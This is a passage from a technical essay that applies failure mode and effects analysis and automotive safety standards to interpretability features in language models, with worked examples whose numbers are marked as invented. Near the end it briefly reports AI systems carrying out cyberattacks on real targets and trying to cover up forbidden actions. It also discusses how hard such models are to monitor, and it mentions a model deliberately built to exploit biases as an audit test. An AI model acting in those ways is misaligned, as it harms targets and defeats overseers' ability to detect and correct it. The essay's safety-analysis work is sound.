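Even without ablation, a model's layers also appear to partly cancel the previous layer's output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. When the researchers changed the strength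 of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

They suggest that layers activate candidate features and that the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. Suppose the threat feature becomes active in layer 10 on the message "This cake is to die for", and layer 11 removes it before any other component responds to it. Avižienis and colleagues would call the activation an error in the model's internal state, but the model has not failed, because its reply is correct.

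Whether the *feature* failed depends on what it was supposed to provide to layer 11. If it should be active only on real threats, it failed, and layer 11 cancelled the effect. If layer 10 only has to supply candidate interpretations, the activation met its requirement. The cancellation alone doesn't show that the feature failed, because a layer could also remove correct information that the model no longer needs. Patrawala and colleagues think such temporary candidates may help explain why SAE latents often activate on texts that don't fit their labels. An operator whose monitor reads layer 10 gets a false alarm either way.

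A misfire that the model corrects can still matter if the correction sometimes fails. For this reason, the Department of Defense asks analysts to consider a second failure when nobody would notice the first. In the press, a welded relay stays welded until someone replaces it, so the other relay could fail months later and cause the accident. A feature's misfire lasts only while the model is processing that input, so the correction would have to fail on the same text. This would rarely happen if the two failures were independent, but an odd phrase that wrongly activates the threat feature in layer 10 may also cause the correction in layer 11 to fail.

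## Can these failures be entered in an FMEA worksheet?

An FMEA worksheet has one row for each failure mode, like the table for the relay in the press, plus columns for the part's function and three ratings. The "known answer" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku make a good test case because researchers have intervened on them and recorded the effects. These features suppress the model's default tendency to decline to answer, and they were active when the model credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write.

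### A worksheet with four rows

Suppose an operator uses the model to answer questions about people. The operator treats the "known answer" features as one part and requires it to be active when the model can answer a question and inactive when it cannot. Because activity is a matter of degree, the requirement needs limits. The operator takes the features' strength on the question about Michael Jordan's sport as 100%. The strength must reach at least 50%† on questions the model can answer and stay below 30%† on questions it cannot. (A dagger marks every invented number in this worked example.)

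| Failure mode | Function not fulfilled | Possible cause | Local effect | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing activation (below 30%†) | Be active when the model can answer | The question uses a rare name for a well-known person | "Can't answer" features stay active | The model declines or evades a question it could answer |
| Spurious activation (30%† or more) | Be inactive when the model cannot answer | The person is familiar, but the model lacks the answer | "Can't answer" features become too weak | The model invents an answer |
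| Wrong strength (30–50%†) | Reach 50%† when the model can answer | The model saw little text about the person | "Can't answer" features become only slightly weaker | The model hesitates or gives a vague answer |
| Wrong downstream use (correct strength, wrong reply) | Make the model decline when the features are inactive | A demand for a one-word answer outweighs the signal to decline | "Can't answer" features are active but have too little influence | The model invents an answer |

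*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues), a guide from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, describes the usual scoring. A team rates how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) and looks at the rows with high numbers first. If each rating runs from 1 to 10, the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. A detection rating of 10 means the failure is almost impossible to detect.

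The operator examines 10,000† questions, of which the model can answer 7,000†. Of the rest, 500† concern familiar people and 2,500† concern unfamiliar ones. The features are spuriously active on 40%† of the unanswerable questions about familiar people and 2%† of those about unfamiliar people, which makes 200† + 50† = 250† cases. The operator rates occurrence as 6† for failures on 0.1%† to 1%† of questions, 8† for 1%† to 10%†, and 10† for anything more frequent.

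| Failure mode | Cases | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing activation | 70† | 3† | 6† | 4† | 72† |
| Spurious activation | 250† | 7† | 8† | 8† | 448† |
| Wrong strength | 280† | 2† | 8† | 6† | 96† |
| Wrong downstream use | 55† | 7† | 6† | 8† | 336† |

An analyst can fill in every cell, but the entries mean what they would for a relay only in some columns.

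### Function and failure mode

The entry in the function column depends on the standard the operator chooses. If the features only had to indicate that a name is familiar, their activity on Karpathy's name would be correct, and the invented citation would move from the row for spurious activation to the one for wrong downstream use. NASA's software engineering handbook describes FMEA as a "bottom-up" technique that requires a fairly detailed design, with only a preliminary analysis of software possible before that design exists. Nobody writes such a design for a trained network, so the operator has to add the requirements afterwards.

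Once the operator has set limits, the failure modes follow easily. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, start from the car industry's FMEA handbook, which lists seven ways for a function to fail. Most of them have a counterpart among features:

| Handbook's failure mode | Counterpart for a feature |
|---|---|
| No function | Missing activation |
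| Partial function | Activation too weak |
| Exceeding function | Activation too strong |
| Unintended function | Spurious activation |
| Delayed function | Correct value in too late a layer |
| Intermittent function | Activation that comes and goes along a text when it should persist |
| Degraded function (loss over time) | None while the weights stay fixed |

Under the handbook's principle, engineers measure a failure mode in the same unit as the function. For a feature, that unit is activation strength. Campean and colleagues argue that exceeding function does not apply when an output is a category, such as the type of a traffic sign, because a category can only be right or wrong. An operator who records only whether a latent is active reduces its strength to a category, so the worksheet loses its row for wrong strength.

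The handbook also has a rule that if a function receives an incorrect input, the analyst should assign the failure to the preceding function. In the example of a rare name, if the model does not recognise the name, its features for that person stay inactive, and so do the "known answer" features, which depend on them. The failure then belongs to the features for the person. Wrong downstream use belongs to the later components, or to their connection with the "known answer" features. The Karpathy case fits this part best, because the model evidently did recognise him.

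### Causes and effects

An engineer can test the cause "the person is familiar" but cannot repair it, since the model will always have learned more about some people than others. A cause in the training would be more useful, such as too few questions about famous people that the model cannot answer. Schmitt and colleagues' FMEA works at that level. They analyse machine learning as a process "rather than a model", with eleven steps from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model. Their failure modes for the first step include incomplete data requests, and requests so late that the model learns from outdated data, such as data from the wrong season.

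Other analysts place the failure modes closer to the product. Schmitt and colleagues mention that Salay and colleagues applied an FMEA to a classification model for automated driving in 2019. Campean and colleagues analyse a cruise control that responds to traffic signs, and treat the AI as one function among several. These levels are compatible because a failure mode at one level can cause a failure at the next. A burnt-out coil, for example, is a failure mode of the coil and a cause of failure in the relay. Similarly, an incomplete data request is a failure mode of the training process and a possible cause of a spurious activation. A worksheet for features would add a level between the training process and the model's output.

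The operator needs intervention experiments to fill in the effects entries. The entry for spurious activation has the best support, because inhibiting the "known answer" features eventually made the model decline to name a paper by Karpathy. The entry for missing activation is less certain. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features in the Jordan dialogue, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" instead of declining. The prompt had asked for a one-word answer, which may have made an ordinary refusal less likely. No experiment on Haiku tested the other two rows in the form the operator needs.

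For these features, the local effect is harder to establish than the effect on the model's reply. For a relay, the local effect is the easiest to establish, because an engineer can measure it at the terminals. Lindsey and colleagues' method holds the activations before a chosen layer at fixed values, which prevents indirect effects there. Any direct effect on a feature before that layer is therefore guaranteed to match their proposed circuit, so observing it does not test the circuit. The effect on the model's reply is not guaranteed in this way, and they regard it as the most important source of validation.

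### Occurrence and severity

An engineer analysing a relay can start from published data. In one widely used collection, 55% of relay failures are failures to trip, 26% are spurious trips and 19% are short circuits. These proportions are averages, but they give a reasonable first estimate for an untested relay.

A similar collection for features would be little use unless it included the mix of inputs. Suppose a library uses the same model to find publications. Of 10,000† questions, 5,000† now ask for something the model does not know about a familiar researcher, and 1,000† ask about an unfamiliar one. At the same error rates, spurious activations rise from 250† to 2,020†. This raises the occurrence rating from 8† to 10† and the RPN from 448† to 560†. The worksheet should therefore give the input mix next to the occurrence rating.

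Severity also depends on the use. An invented citation is a nuisance to someone who will look up the paper anyway, but much more serious in a court filing. The same is true of the relay, whose failure to close was safe in one circuit and dangerous in another.

The RPN is a crude guide for any kind of part. Severity ratings only rank the effects, so an effect rated 6 need not be twice as bad as one rated 3. In the example, wrong strength has a higher RPN than missing activation (96† against 72†) even though its effect is milder, and a small change in the ratings could reverse the order. The number of cases and a description of the harm are more informative than the RPN.

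### Detection

An operator cannot tell from the "known answer" latents alone whether their activation is spurious, because they are active both on a question about Jordan, which the model can answer, and on one about Karpathy, which it cannot. The operator also needs independent evidence about whether the model has the answer.

One can look for other latents whose activity differs between failed and successful runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried this in May 2026 with GPT-2 small, which failed on 61 of their 300 indirect object prompts. They compared 24,576 latents in one layer and found 146 whose average activity differed by more than chance would explain, even after a strict correction for the number of latents. For 105 latents, the difference was large.

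The strongest was the latent with a label about cryptographic keys, which averaged 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. An engineer who used it as an alarm would have caught 42 of the 61 failures, with 3 false alarms. But the latent mostly detected the phrase "the keys", so the alarm would have missed nearly all of the 19 failures on prompts without it. Searching the prompt for those two words would have worked about as well. The latent ranked a random failure above a random success 83.9% of the time, and the counts give 83.8% for the word search if ties count as half.

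Two classifiers improved the detection. One combined the 100 latents with the largest differences and scored 92.7%, and the other used the model's raw activations and scored 92.9%. The latents had the advantage of labels, which led the researchers to the problem with "the keys". When they removed the prompts with that phrase, only 5 latents still passed the test for significance, although 19 failures are enough to reveal only large differences.

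Some latents were more active when the model succeeded. One with a label about offering things to others averaged 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures, which makes sense in sentences about giving. An unusually low value could in principle indicate a missing activation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi put little weight on this result because it did not hold up in the smaller set of prompts. They also warn that anyone building a monitor would have to choose its threshold on real traffic.

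A better check for invented citations is to search a library catalogue for every paper the model names. If this lowers the detection rating for spurious activations from 8† to 2†, the RPN falls from 448† to 112†. The same check covers wrong downstream use, because it examines the reply and so works whichever part failed. It would not help with missing activations, where the model names no paper. The operator could find those by asking reworded versions of questions that the model has answered correctly before.

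### Harm without a failure

Carmakers can describe such cases without saying that anything has failed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) concerns hazards caused by *functional insufficiencies*, which may be in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of its electrical and electronic parts. It excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. The software company itemis gives the example of a camera that misses an obstacle in low sun. The camera has no fault and works exactly as specified, but its performance is inadequate for the situation.

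The low sun is a *triggering condition*, the circumstance in which the insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour. ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions together. The four rows of the worksheet might look like this:

| Row in the FMEA | Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| Missing activation | The features depend on recognising the name | A question that uses a rare name for a well-known person |
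| Spurious activation | The features respond to familiarity as well as to known answers | A question about an obscure detail of a famous person's work |
| Wrong strength | Activity is weaker for people who are rare in the training data | An answerable question about a minor public figure |
| Wrong downstream use | The signal to decline has too little influence | An unanswerable question that demands a one-word reply |

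This framing suits networks in one respect, because it describes a fixed weakness that has no effect until the right input arrives. It also gives the input its own column, whereas the FMEA worksheet mentions it only as a possible cause. In each of five sets of prompts, GPT-2 failed on 75–93% of those containing the phrase "the keys". An engineer could record the phrase there as a triggering condition, and warn users about it, before anyone had found the mechanism.

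The two framings are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Under IEC 61508, a part fails if it operates "in any way other than as required". If a camera was required to detect obstacles in all daylight and misses them in low sun, it has failed, and the failure is systematic. If it only had to meet the manufacturer's stated contrast and resolution, it has not failed, and the insufficiency is in the choice of camera. For a feature with no written requirement, the term "functional insufficiency" lets us describe the problem without judging whether the feature itself has failed. But the operator still has to decide what the whole system should do, because insufficiency is judged against that.

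Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that ISO 21448 suggests analysing the system's architecture for insufficiencies but gives no concrete method for doing so and no detailed guidance on rating severity. They propose a model of errors that develop over time, and sort sequences of errors into patterns. A list of ways for each feature to misfire could similarly give the engineer specific insufficiencies to look for.

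An FMEA lists only failure modes that someone has thought of. ISO 21448, by contrast, has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. The assistant's operator could check a random sample of replies without first choosing a feature, which might reveal problems missing from the worksheet.

The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), combines the two framings. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". Under this scope, an AI element can fail, but not every bad output has to be classed as a failure. The document's clause on error concepts has sections on the chain from cause to effect, classes of root cause, and classifying errors by their effect on safety.

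Under these categories, the assistant's false citation most naturally counts as an output insufficiency, since the citation is what the model delivers. The spurious activation is then an earlier step in the causal chain. A bit flip in a stored weight would be a random hardware error, and a bug in the software that runs the model would be a systematic error. It is less clear whether the training that produced the spurious activation is also a systematic error. Under IEC 61508, it more likely counts as one if the activation violates a requirement, because the operator can remove the cause only by changing the design or the training.

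### How much a filled worksheet proves

An FMEA worksheet can cover only some of these failures. Lindsey and colleagues' transcoder had 30 million latents, so listing three failure modes for each would make 90 million rows, not counting cases where later computation uses a latent wrongly. At one minute† per row, a person would need about 170 years† of continuous work to fill them in, and the list would still be incomplete. The transcoder replaces only the multilayer perceptrons and takes the model's attention patterns as given, so an error in where the model attends would have no row of its own. A row for a single failure also wouldn't capture several features misfiring together.

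This matters most when an analysis finds nothing wrong. Developers sometimes present the evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a structured argument called a safety case. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problems with their methods would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance the methods would miss the problem.

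The size of the update depends on how often the methods would find a real problem. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous before the analysis, and d the probability that the analysis would reveal the danger if it existed. If the analysis never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the new probability is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 10%† and d is 25%†, the result is 7.7%†. If d is 95%† instead, the result is 0.6%†. Nobody knows d for a worksheet of features, and it can't be worked out by counting the completed rows. Researchers could estimate it by hiding known flaws in test models, as Marks and colleagues did with the model that exploits biases, and recording how many a team finds. The estimate would be uncertain for flaws unlike the hidden ones.

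Finding a problem is stronger evidence than not finding one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". The Karpathy intervention is good evidence that a spurious activation can contribute to a false citation, but an empty worksheet row for some other feature would be poor evidence that the feature is harmless.

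Positive findings can be wrong too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, since sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

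The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. For a worksheet, this could mean giving an analyst activations from a trained model and a random one without saying which is which. If the analyst fills in equally convincing labels, functions and causes for both, those columns are not evidence about what the trained model learned. It would be harder to get equally convincing intervention results from the random model, because it does not give sensible answers that a feature could change.

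A complete worksheet is also becoming less likely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how they interact, work that would have supplied an FMEA's list of parts. The team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

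One reason Lindsey gives is a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone. Both suggest a more modest use for the worksheet. An investigator can start with an incident, such as the false citation, and fill in only the rows that might explain it, instead of starting with every part and predicting the effects. This requires a reliable account of only a few features, and the investigator already knows the harmful effect is real.
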